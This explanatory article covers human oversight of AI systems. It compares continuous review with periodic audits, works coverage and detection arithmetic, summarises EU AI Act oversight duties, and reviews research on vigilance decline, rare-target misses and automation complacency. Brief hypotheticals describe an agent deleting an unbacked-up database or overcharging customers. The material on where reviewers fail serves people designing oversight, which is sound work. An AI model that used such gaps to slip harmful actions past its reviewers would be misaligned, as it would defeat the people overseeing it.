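# Reviewer fatigue and coverage in human oversight of AI systems: continuous review compared with periodic audits

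## What continuous review and periodic audits are

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check what the system does and can correct or stop it. The system might score loan applications or remove posts from a social network. It might also be an agent, a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps by itself. Such systems often produce far more in a day than their overseers can read carefully, so someone has to decide which outputs people will review and when.

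In *continuous review*, a person examines every output or action as the system operates, or watches the system without a break. Examples include a clerk who approves each refund before it goes out and the safety driver in a self-driving car. In a *periodic audit*, a person examines selected outputs at chosen times, usually after the fact. For example, a compliance officer might pull 200 of last month's chat transcripts and read them closely. In a mixed form, software screens everything and people check what it flags. Sending a case to a person instead of letting it proceed automatically is called *escalation*.

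### Review before and after an action takes effect

A reviewer who sees a payment before it leaves the account can stop it. If the review happens a week later, the reviewer can only try to recover the money and get the fault fixed so that similar payments do not go out. If on Monday an agent deletes a database that has no backup, an audit on Friday cannot undo the loss. An audit is much more useful when a faulty rule makes the agent overcharge ten customers every day, because finding the fault can stop further overcharges. How many it prevents depends on the *detection delay*, the time from the start of a failure to its discovery.

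The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes oversight during operation as the most consequential kind because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. Sampling usually happens after the fact, and the same paper calls it "inherently retrospective", but it can also be done beforehand. For example, a company could hold a random 4% of an agent's actions for approval and let the rest through.

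Live review can also come too late. The EDPS gives the example of software that picks out people for arrest and search. An officer may look at the match and release the suspect, but only after the arrest.

An approval checkpoint lets a person review an AI agent's action before the agent takes it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, places these checkpoints in the harness, the software that turns a model's outputs into actions. The report also lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures that worry safety researchers.

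### Counting the harmful outputs that reviewers catch

However an organisation arranges its reviewers, the number of harmful outputs they catch follows from one identity:

harmful outputs caught = harmful outputs × coverage of harmful outputs × detection rate

*Coverage* is the share of all outputs that a person examines, and *coverage of harmful outputs* is the share of harmful outputs that a person examines. The *detection rate* is the share of examined harmful outputs that the reviewer recognises as harmful. By definition, the share of all harmful outputs that review catches equals the coverage of harmful outputs multiplied by the detection rate, since reviewers can only catch outputs they examine.

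Suppose a service's agents carry out 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful (all numbers in this example are invented). The *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are harmful, is 0.1%. The *reviewer capacity*, the number of cases a reviewer can examine in a period before accuracy falls, is 400 actions a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Reviewing every action therefore takes 25 reviewers. If they recognise 80% of the harmful actions, they catch 8 a day and miss 2.

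One reviewer who checks 400 randomly chosen actions a day covers 4% of the total and, on average, 4% of the harmful ones. The reviewer catches an average of 10 × 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.32 harmful actions a day, or about one every three days, and catches none on roughly 72% of days.

Now suppose software picks the 400 actions, and 7 of the 10 harmful ones are among them. Coverage is still 4%, but coverage of harmful actions is 70%.

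| Arrangement | Coverage | Coverage of harmful outputs | Caught per day | Harmful actions nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 reviewers, every action | 100% | 100% | 8 | 0 |
| One reviewer, 400 at random | 4% | 4% | 0.32 | 9.6 |
| One reviewer, 400 flagged by software | 4% | 70% | 5.6 | 3 |

The *alert precision* in the last row, the share of alerts that concern a harmful output, is 7 in 400, or 1.75%. The software missed three harmful actions, which are among the 9,600 that nobody reviews. To find out that such actions exist, the organisation needs a *baseline random sample*, in which people review a small share of outputs chosen at random, regardless of risk score.

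Every row assumes a detection rate of 80%, which is a strong assumption. One reviewer could instead skim all 10,000 actions, at just under three seconds each. According to the identity, the reviewer only has to recognise more than 3.2% of the harmful actions for skimming to catch more than the random sample does. But the identity leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer also marks 5% of harmless actions as harmful, skimming halts about 500 legitimate actions a day, against about 20 for the careful sampler with the same error rate. The detection rate at three seconds per action is also unknown until someone measures it, usually with a *seeded test*, which places a known harmful item among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports do this with fictional threats in X-ray images of luggage, and the EDPS recommends the practice as a model for keeping overseers of automated decisions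 alert.

Researchers use separate names for the ways in which detection can suffer:

- A *vigilance decrement* is a fall in detection as time spent on a monitoring task grows.
- A *prevalence effect* is a fall in detection as the thing looked for becomes rarer, whatever the time on task.
- *Automation complacency* is reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right.
- *Approval fatigue* is approving requests by habit after many similar ones.

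The EDPS combines the first two when it warns that rare errors can lead to a decline in vigilance over time. They are worth separating because shorter shifts don't make harmful outputs more common.

### Thresholds, false alarms and the ability to tell

A reviewer may have a low detection rate because she cannot tell harmful items from harmless ones, or only because she wants strong evidence before she flags anything. Suppose a bank clerk checks 20,000 card payments in a month, and 200 of them are fraudulent (these figures are also invented). The base rate is 1%. She flags 160 of the frauds, a detection rate of 80%. She also flags 990 of the 19,800 honest payments, which gives her a *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless items that she marks as harmful, of 5%. Only 160 of her 1,150 flags are right, about 14%, because honest payments outnumber frauds by 99 to 1. If there were 20 frauds instead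 of 200 and her two rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of her flags would be right.

Her manager, tired of complaints from customers, now tells her to flag a payment only when she is quite sure. This raises her *decision threshold*, the amount of evidence she wants before she calls a payment fraudulent. Her false-alarm rate drops to 1%, which spares almost 800 customers a false alarm. Her detection rate also drops, to about 56%, so 88 frauds get through instead of 40.

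She is no worse at judging payments than she was. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, has a separate measure for the ability itself, called *discriminability*:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The formula assumes that the evidence from harmful items and the evidence from harmless ones form two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the gap between their peaks. Before the manager's instruction, the clerk's d′ was 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. Afterwards it is 0.15 − (−2.33), again about 2.5. If the bank then shows her where the customer's phone was during the purchase, she might catch 90% of frauds at the same 1% false-alarm rate. That would be a real improvement, raising her d′ to 3.6.

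The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The EDPS contrasts a bank that annoys a customer by blocking a legitimate payment with a clinic that misses a breast cancer.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has a provision on human oversight, Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement as examples of the uses in this class, along with AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that develop such systems) must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the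 overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide against using the system in a given case, or override or reverse its output;
- halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

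None of this obliges anyone to review every output. The closest duty applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. A deployer (the organisation that uses the system) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This duty covers only the matches a deployer acts on, and EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Other laws may still require a person to be involved in particular decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

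Deployers have their own duties under *Article 26*, as worded on the European Commission's page in May 2026. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and they must monitor the system's operation. They can decide how to organise their own resources. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Without those logs, auditors would later have little to examine.

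Whether a deployer could satisfy Article 14 with audits alone would depend on the risk. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, describes this type of oversight for software that decides on pay rises, in which the overseers ignore individual decisions and check that the overall results respect a set level of parity. A quarterly audit, with nobody able to halt the system between audits, seems hard to reconcile with the provisions on overriding and stopping. Checking a daily sample and keeping a person on call with a stop button seems easier to defend. The courts have not yet had to settle this because the article does not apply yet.

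The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed the dates on which the high-risk rules take effect. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety legislation listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Legal 500 notes that these dates are fixed and do not depend on technical standards being ready. Adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because under the European Commission's guidelines, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), human involvement does not affect the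 classification.

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate either. It requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised the bias, as an open challenge. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers and that this does too little about design and working context as causes of the bias. The criticism seems fair, since the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets.

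### When a human check is effective

Following earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS paper lists four things a reviewer needs: a technical means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the authority to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is trying to prevent harm. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation and reports no experiment of its own.

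Two of its cases show how oversight can fail even when people are assigned to check a system's decisions. Poland's employment offices used a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisors could formally override it, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees passed the notices on without proper review.

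Nominal coverage could have been 100% in both cases. The Polish case also shows a limit of the identity above, which counts a harmful output as caught once a reviewer recognises it, even if the reviewer isn't allowed to override it and so can't prevent the harm.

The EDPS therefore wants outside auditors to examine the reviewers as well as the system. It cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show whether the officers checked the recommendations carefully. If the system were right 95% of the time, careful officers would agree with it 95% of the time, but officers who barely looked might too. An auditor also has to know how often the officers agreed when the system was wrong.

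Another remedy in the paper is the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks the first one's decision or judges the case independently. If two reviewers each catch 80% and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. But in the running example, reviewing each action twice means the same working time covers only 200 actions instead of 400, and the expected catch from a random sample falls from 0.32 to 0.19 a day. Double checking makes more sense where a single mistake can do serious harm, as when a face match leads to an arrest.

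The EDPS recommends reviewing a representative sample, with higher rates where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Its main concern is for people outside the sample, whose cases may contain errors that no reviewer sees. They can still appeal, which brings their case to a person even though no sample or screening program picked it, but only if they know that something went wrong. Melanie Fink, a legal scholar who has written a commentary on Article 14, says in an interview summarised by Leiden University (2026) that people are not great at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but can give those affected a hearing.

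## Whether reviewers get worse the longer they work

The running example assumes that its invented reviewer recognises 80% of harmful actions all day long, but research on attention gives some reason to doubt that real reviewers would. During the Second World War, a Royal Air Force report found that radar operators began to miss more submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and more aircraft after about 45. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, describe how the psychologist Norman Mackworth followed this up. He had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended shifts of at most 30 minutes for work that needs constant vigilance.

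Psychologists mostly explain this vigilance decrement in one of two ways. On the overload account, also called resource theory, sustained attention uses up limited mental resources. On the underload account, the work is so monotonous that people's minds wander and they miss targets. The two accounts call for opposite remedies, because slowing the flow of items should help an overloaded reviewer but would bore an underloaded one even more. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) points out that laboratory results favour the overload account, because detection falls more steeply when items arrive faster.

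### Two ways to miss more

A reviewer who catches fewer harmful items late in a shift may only have raised her decision threshold, as the bank clerk did after her manager's instruction. Her false alarms show whether she has. Suppose, using invented figures, that she examines 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless items early in her shift and the same mix again later.

| | Harmful items flagged, of 100 | Harmless items flagged, of 1,000 | d′ |
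|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the shift | 80 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Later, with a raised threshold | 70 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Later, with lost discriminability | 70 | 90 | 1.9 |

She misses ten more harmful items in each later case. If her threshold has risen, her manager could undo the change by asking her to flag more readily, which would add 25 false alarms. If she has become less able to tell harmful items from harmless ones, the same instruction would recover some of the misses but further raise a false alarm rate that has already gone up. Rest might help her more if tiredness is the cause.

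### Breast screening

In the English breast screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms separately, and one or more colleagues settle any disagreement. Both readers normally go through a batch in the same order, so if they tire, they are both at their worst for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, proposed that one reader should go through the batch backwards. Their trial randomly assigned batches to four groups: both readers forwards, both backwards, only the first backwards, or only the second backwards. Because both readers went backwards in some batches, a reader who noticed the reversed order still couldn't tell whether the other reader's order was different.

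Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) report in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* that reading order made no difference to cancer detection. Among 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, screening found cancer in 0.88% when the two readers worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer per 2,000 women (0.05 percentage points), but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.04. Only 16 centres had systems that hid the first reader's decision from the second, but the result there was the same. The median batch was 35 women, less than half an hour's work, so the trial could not show much about longer sessions.

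But readers often read several batches without stopping. In their 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's time stamps to group these batches into sessions, counting any gap of 20 minutes or more as a break. The analysis covers 1,069,566 women and 360 readers. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women (0.82%). Doctors diagnosed another 2,046 from symptoms within three years. The researchers used these diagnoses as a rough count of missed cancers, although some will have grown only after the screening.

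Over 200 consecutive cases, which took most readers two hours or more, the researchers found no significant fall in the cancer detection rate or in the share of cancers detected. The recall rate, the share of women a reader wanted to call back for further tests, fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case and 3.24% at the 200th. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between 4.66% and 3.24% is 28,400 women. Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per case to 55.

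The paper's data show no significant fall in cancer detection, but they are compatible with a modest decline as well as with steady detection. In its model, every five further cases multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a drop in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% drop to a 3% rise.

The pattern resembles the raised threshold in the table, since the readers' decision threshold went up while their d′ did not change. The paper describes this as an improvement in accuracy. More of the decisions were right, because over 99% of the women had no cancer found at screening and fewer of them got a false alarm, but the readers did not become better at telling cancers from harmless shadows. The researchers suggest that detection held up because English readers start out by recalling women with minimal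 signs of cancer, so the women a somewhat stricter reader no longer recalls are mostly healthy.

The order in which the women's scans were read does not explain the falling recall rate. In the trial, women at their first screening had a recall rate of 7.8%, against 3.2% for those who had attended before. If clinics booked first-timers early in the day, readers working through the list in order would recall fewer women as they went, even if their judgment stayed the same, and readers starting from the other end would recall more. But in the trial arm with opposite orders, recall fell in both directions.

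Reversing the list does not control for differences between readers. Quick, confident readers who recall few women might also choose long sessions, and would then supply most of the late cases. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only sessions above a minimum length, and the recall rate still fell. Another kind of selection is harder to remove. Readers who feel tired can stop, so the 200th case is always read by someone who was willing to go on. The finding therefore applies to readers who are free to stop when they choose.

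Detection did decline slightly in Norway. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. They estimate that the radiologists flagged 88.6% of cancers at the tenth case of a batch, 87.7% at the 60th and 85.9% at the 150th. The false-alarm rate also fell, from 5.2% at the tenth case to 4.1% at the 150th. These figures give a d′ of 2.83 at the tenth case and 2.82 at the 150th, so the Norwegian decline also looks like a shift in threshold. In 10,000 readings that include 50 cancers, radiologists performing as they did at the 150th case would miss one or two more cancers than at the tenth and raise about 110 fewer false alarms.

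The Norwegian data also have weaknesses. They omit cancers that both radiologists overlooked, because a miss counted only if the other radiologist flagged the case. Radiologists also seem to have known about some suspicious cases and read them first. They correctly flagged cancer in 7.2 per 1,000 of the first three cases in a batch, compared with 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th. The researchers left the first three cases out of their model, but cancers may still have been scarcer later in a batch, and scarcity can itself lower detection. They suggest batches of 60 to 70 cases, partly because reading that many takes about as long as the laboratory decrement takes to appear, but their estimates show a gradual decline with no sharp drop at that point.

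Harder images may tire readers sooner. In the training study *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, overall accuracy tended to worsen when readers assessed more than 50 scans in a batch. Each scan contains more images than a mammogram, and the readers were assessing a test set rather than making decisions about patients.

### Baggage screening

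At European airports, security officers must take a break or rotate to another task after 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images. According to Buser and colleagues, this limit does not come from research on baggage, and people in the field believe it came from vigilance experiments.

Over four months at an international airport, 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 colleagues kept to about 20 minutes. The group allowed longer sessions caught 85.5% of the fictional threats the airport inserted as tests, and the other group caught 85.7%. This is reassuring, but the longer sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so few of them tested a full hour. Hit rates also varied so much between screeners that a true difference of four percentage points could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

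Within the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when bags came at a low or average rate but declined when they came fast. An earlier study of airport data by Meuter and Lacherez also found a decline only at high rates. Above 5.4 images a minute, screeners' hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

Boredom is a poor explanation for a decline that appears only when screeners are busy. Simple exhaustion doesn't fit well either, because the screeners got faster with time and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues prefer Rubinstein's proposal that people in long search tasks save effort by speeding up and by saying "threat" less often. The mammogram readers did much the same. We can't tell from the airport data whether the screeners also got worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, because nobody recorded which of the rejected bags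 were harmless.

Breaks also made little difference to detection in a simulation. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), professional screeners inspected images for an hour, either without breaks or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Performance did not decline in either group, but the screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

### Decision fatigue

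Many people who review AI outputs have to weigh a case as well as spot something in it. *Decision fatigue* is the idea that making decisions is tiring and makes later decisions worse, typically because people fall back on whatever choice is easy or safe. The best-known evidence comes from a study of Israeli parole boards. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* summarises its findings: prisoners whose cases came up early were significantly more likely to get parole, and the chances recovered after the lunch break. The parole researchers took the order of cases to be more or less random and concluded that tired judges default to refusing parole.

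Critics mainly argued that the study overestimated the size of the effect. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, mention an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect, and later court studies with evidence for and against it. They also criticize the wider literature because researchers have counted more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer recommendations for surgery and higher urgency ratings all as signs of decision fatigue, usually without predicting the direction of the effect beforehand. This means almost any trend over a working day can be taken as confirmation.

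Some of the supporting evidence nevertheless comes from a large sample. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, which covers 23 articles, includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. That study measured accuracy, which most of the medical studies did not. However, analysts may issue more forecasts on days when earnings are hardest to predict, which could also explain the drop in accuracy.

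Andersson and colleagues fixed their predictions and analysis before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses at a Swedish medical advice line. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-step scale. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, to be on the safe side, and would more often choose the rating they usually give for that type of complaint.

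The main comparison uses the early afternoon, when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour. Both groups took callers from the same queue, in an order nobody arranged. A second comparison is between busy runs of calls just before a break and those just after.

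Neither prediction came true. In the overlap, tired nurses rated calls higher by 0.07 of a step, and the upper end of the 95% interval was about 0.15. Before breaks, the small differences were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The paper reports that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. That figure depends heavily on the statistical model, in which even huge effects were plausible beforehand. For the urgency ratings in the overlap, a model built around small effects would have given much weaker support for "no effect". The narrow interval is better evidence, and any effect within it would be too small to matter much in practice.

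The same data also show how easily one could mistake a time-of-day effect for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m. and 21.1% around midnight, but people who call at midnight probably differ from people who call in the morning. Among nurses who answered calls at the same hour, hardly any fatigue effect remained. A firm that found the reviewers of its AI system approving more in the evening would face the same problem, since the system may be doing different work by then.

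An important limitation of the study is that nobody knew which ratings were correct. If the nurses had become less accurate in both directions at once, leaving the average unchanged, these tests would probably have missed it.

### Why the clock and the clinic differ

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues count 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the Medline database, but could find only four of these before their own that took place in real work. Two were the Norwegian study and the one at the airport, and the other two were on radar. One of the radar studies, a wartime report, found a decline, but it gives few details and doesn't state the number of operators. The other inserted simulated targets into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators.

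Mackworth's task differed from mammography in several respects at once, which makes it hard to say what matters most:

- **Pace.** The clock hand moved whether or not the observer was ready, and a missed jump was gone for good. A mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants.
- **Expertise.** The English mammogram readers were specialists who had to read at least 5,000 cases a year. This can't be the whole explanation, because novices in a simulated baggage task did equally well under different break schedules.
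- **Breaks.** The mammogram readers could stop when they liked. In the laboratory, both chosen and imposed breaks can reduce the decrement, though not in every experiment.
- **Stakes.** No plane crashes if a volunteer misses a jump of the clock hand. Radiologists are known to perform differently on test sets and on patients.

Pace has the best support because it made a difference within a single line of work in both airport studies, although the busy periods were not randomly assigned.

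### What this means for people who review AI

None of these studies involved AI outputs, so applying them to people who review AI is an inference. Which study fits best depends on the task. Someone who reads finished transcripts at her own speed works much like a mammogram reader. Someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past and must hit a stop button in time is closer to Mackworth's observers. Work on an approval queue can resemble either. The request stays on the screen, but if forty agents are waiting, the reviewer is under the same pressure as a screener with a line of passengers.

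The evidence doesn't support a compulsory break every 20 minutes for reviewers who read at their own pace. Resting for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of work would also cut the reviewer's capacity from 400 actions a day to 267. If she caught 80% of the harmful actions she examined on that schedule, she would catch more in total than without breaks only if working straight through pushed her average detection rate below about 53%. None of the field studies found a fall close to that size. Where a person must approve every action, the firm in the earlier example would need 38 reviewers instead of 25, unless it accepted delays.

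Breaks can also bring more false alarms. English mammogram readers recalled about 4.7% of women just after a break of 20 minutes or more, and about 5% at the start of a working day. For people reviewing an AI's actions, this might mean more legitimate actions blocked after each break. People should still get rest, since breaks made the simulated hour of baggage screening less distressing. The sensible arrangement is to let reviewers decide when to stop, without penalizing them for it. Screeners in the field study said the best session length was about 32 minutes.

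Live monitoring calls for more caution. When events pass quickly and nobody can replay them in time, rotating reviewers after about 30 minutes is a reasonable precaution, though the evidence for that number comes mostly from laboratories. If a firm can make the agent pause until the reviewer answers, pausing is probably better than rotation because it removes the feature of the task most likely to cause the decline. The firm also has to limit how many requests pile up, or the reviewer will hurry anyway.

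A firm can check for a decline among its own reviewers by placing seeded tests early and late in their sessions and recording false alarms along with hits. To detect a fall in hit rate from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, it needs about 290 seeded items in each half of the session. With two items per half each day, a single reviewer would need 145 working days to complete them, and a team of 25 would need six. Keeping each reviewer's results is also worthwhile, because differences between screeners at the airport accounted for more than five times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined.

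## Why rare failures and reliable systems make reviewers miss more

A reviewer can overlook a harmful action even at the start of her shift, because she rarely sees one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this prevalence effect in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), with volunteers who looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that an image had no tool when tools were rare. In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with realistic X-ray images of luggage. People missed 20% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 46% when 2% did. Rich, Kunar and colleagues found in *Why do we miss rare targets?* (2008) that the effect persists even if the target stands out by a single simple feature.

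### How rarity changes a search

Psychologists think rare targets raise the decision threshold, the evidence people need before they report a target, and lower the *quitting threshold*, the time they keep searching before they answer that nothing is there. In support of this, the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Someone reading an agent's transcript might therefore see a suspicious line and let it pass, or stop reading before she gets to it. Telling her to flag more readily would help only with the lines she reads.

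Raising the decision threshold is partly sensible. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2.5, like the bank clerk, and considers a missed harmful item and a false alarm equally bad. If p is the base rate of harmful items, she makes the fewest mistakes by flagging an item only when a harmful item is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely as a harmless one to produce the evidence she sees.

| Base rate | Ratio she should require | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
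|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 1% | 99 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 7% | 0.003% |

She is equally skilled and careful in every row. At a base rate of 0.1% she misses 93% of the harmful items because she treats both mistakes as equally bad, and flagging more would cause more errors than it prevented. The two mistakes rarely do equal damage, so reviewers need to know how much each one does. If a missed harmful action does 999 times as much damage as a needless block, she should flag as readily at 0.1% as she would at 50% if both did equal damage.

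When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one. Knowing about this shift may not be enough to prevent it, because it seems to be largely a habit. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Decision thresholds rose by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, but the ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

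Thresholds rose more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback nearly always confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such prompt feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and broadened a category as clear examples became rarer. A team that judges whether a chatbot's replies are rude might start flagging milder replies as the chatbot improves.

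Some misses are hasty answers. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that searchers could often correct these mistakes when they had the chance. Holding an approved action for a few seconds would give a reviewer a similar chance, but it wouldn't help if she had never noticed the harmful line.

### Very rare items and professional searchers

Laboratories can't easily test base rates far below 1%, because volunteers would have to look at thousands of images to see a few targets. Mitroff and Biggs avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for prohibited items in X-rayed bags. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of 78 items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those items only 27% of the time, compared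 with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

Mitroff and Biggs report in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014) that detection fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in an item's frequency. The players were not professionals, and they had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so some of the decline may come from unfamiliarity.

The frequency of each type of item matters, as well as the overall base rate. In the running example, 10 of 10,000 daily actions are harmful. If each of those ten is a different type, such as a leaked password or a payment to the wrong account, each type makes up 0.01% of the actions.

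The most informative study of professionals comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 test mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. Half of the test cases showed cancer, but only about 1% of all the mammograms did, including the test cases. Each test case went to one radiologist, and together they missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 test cases in a laboratory, with cancer in half of them, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

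The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the miss rates, these figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The radiologists may therefore have become somewhat worse at distinguishing cancers from other cases in the clinic, as well as raising their thresholds, but 50 cancers are too few to tell.

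The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the base rate. A false alarm in the laboratory didn't bring a healthy woman back for more tests, so the radiologists had less reason to avoid one. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory isn't a clinic, but people in a real clinic would almost certainly have noticed a cancer rate of 50%.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar pattern among American screeners. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many prohibited objects. They were better at spotting the objects in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where the objects were rare again.

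### Why more breaks would not cure it

A break can make a reviewer less tired, but harmful actions are just as rare when she comes back. The radiologists' laboratory session took about three hours, yet they found more of the cancers than they had in their normal work. If tiredness were the main cause of the misses, they should have missed many cancers in such a long session.

A recent experiment suggests that breaks could still help somewhat. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 online volunteers each search 1,420 times for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for some volunteers and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, the volunteers had to say whether they had been thinking about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers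 accounted for mind wandering, the base rate added little to their predictions.

Dewis and colleagues don't claim that mind wandering explains the whole effect, and one of their results is another reason for caution. In searches without a target, volunteers in the rare-target group did not clearly report more mind wandering than the others. Those searches made up 90% of that group's work, so if long runs of empty images bore people, the difference should have appeared there. The researchers also didn't control whose mind wandered, and they didn't test breaks. Breaks may prevent some misses if they reduce mind wandering, but they won't make a reviewer expect more harmful actions than she has been seeing.

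### When the machine is usually right

Reviewers of a reliable AI system have few failures to find and less reason to look for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise her point that the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose skill and awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

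Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation complacency in 2010 and concluded that it occurs when people have other tasks competing for their attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. In one well-known experiment, volunteers handled parts of a simulated flight themselves while a program monitored the engines. They caught fewer of the program's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. How closely people check a machine therefore depends on their competing work and on how steady the machine has seemed, as well as on how reliable it is.

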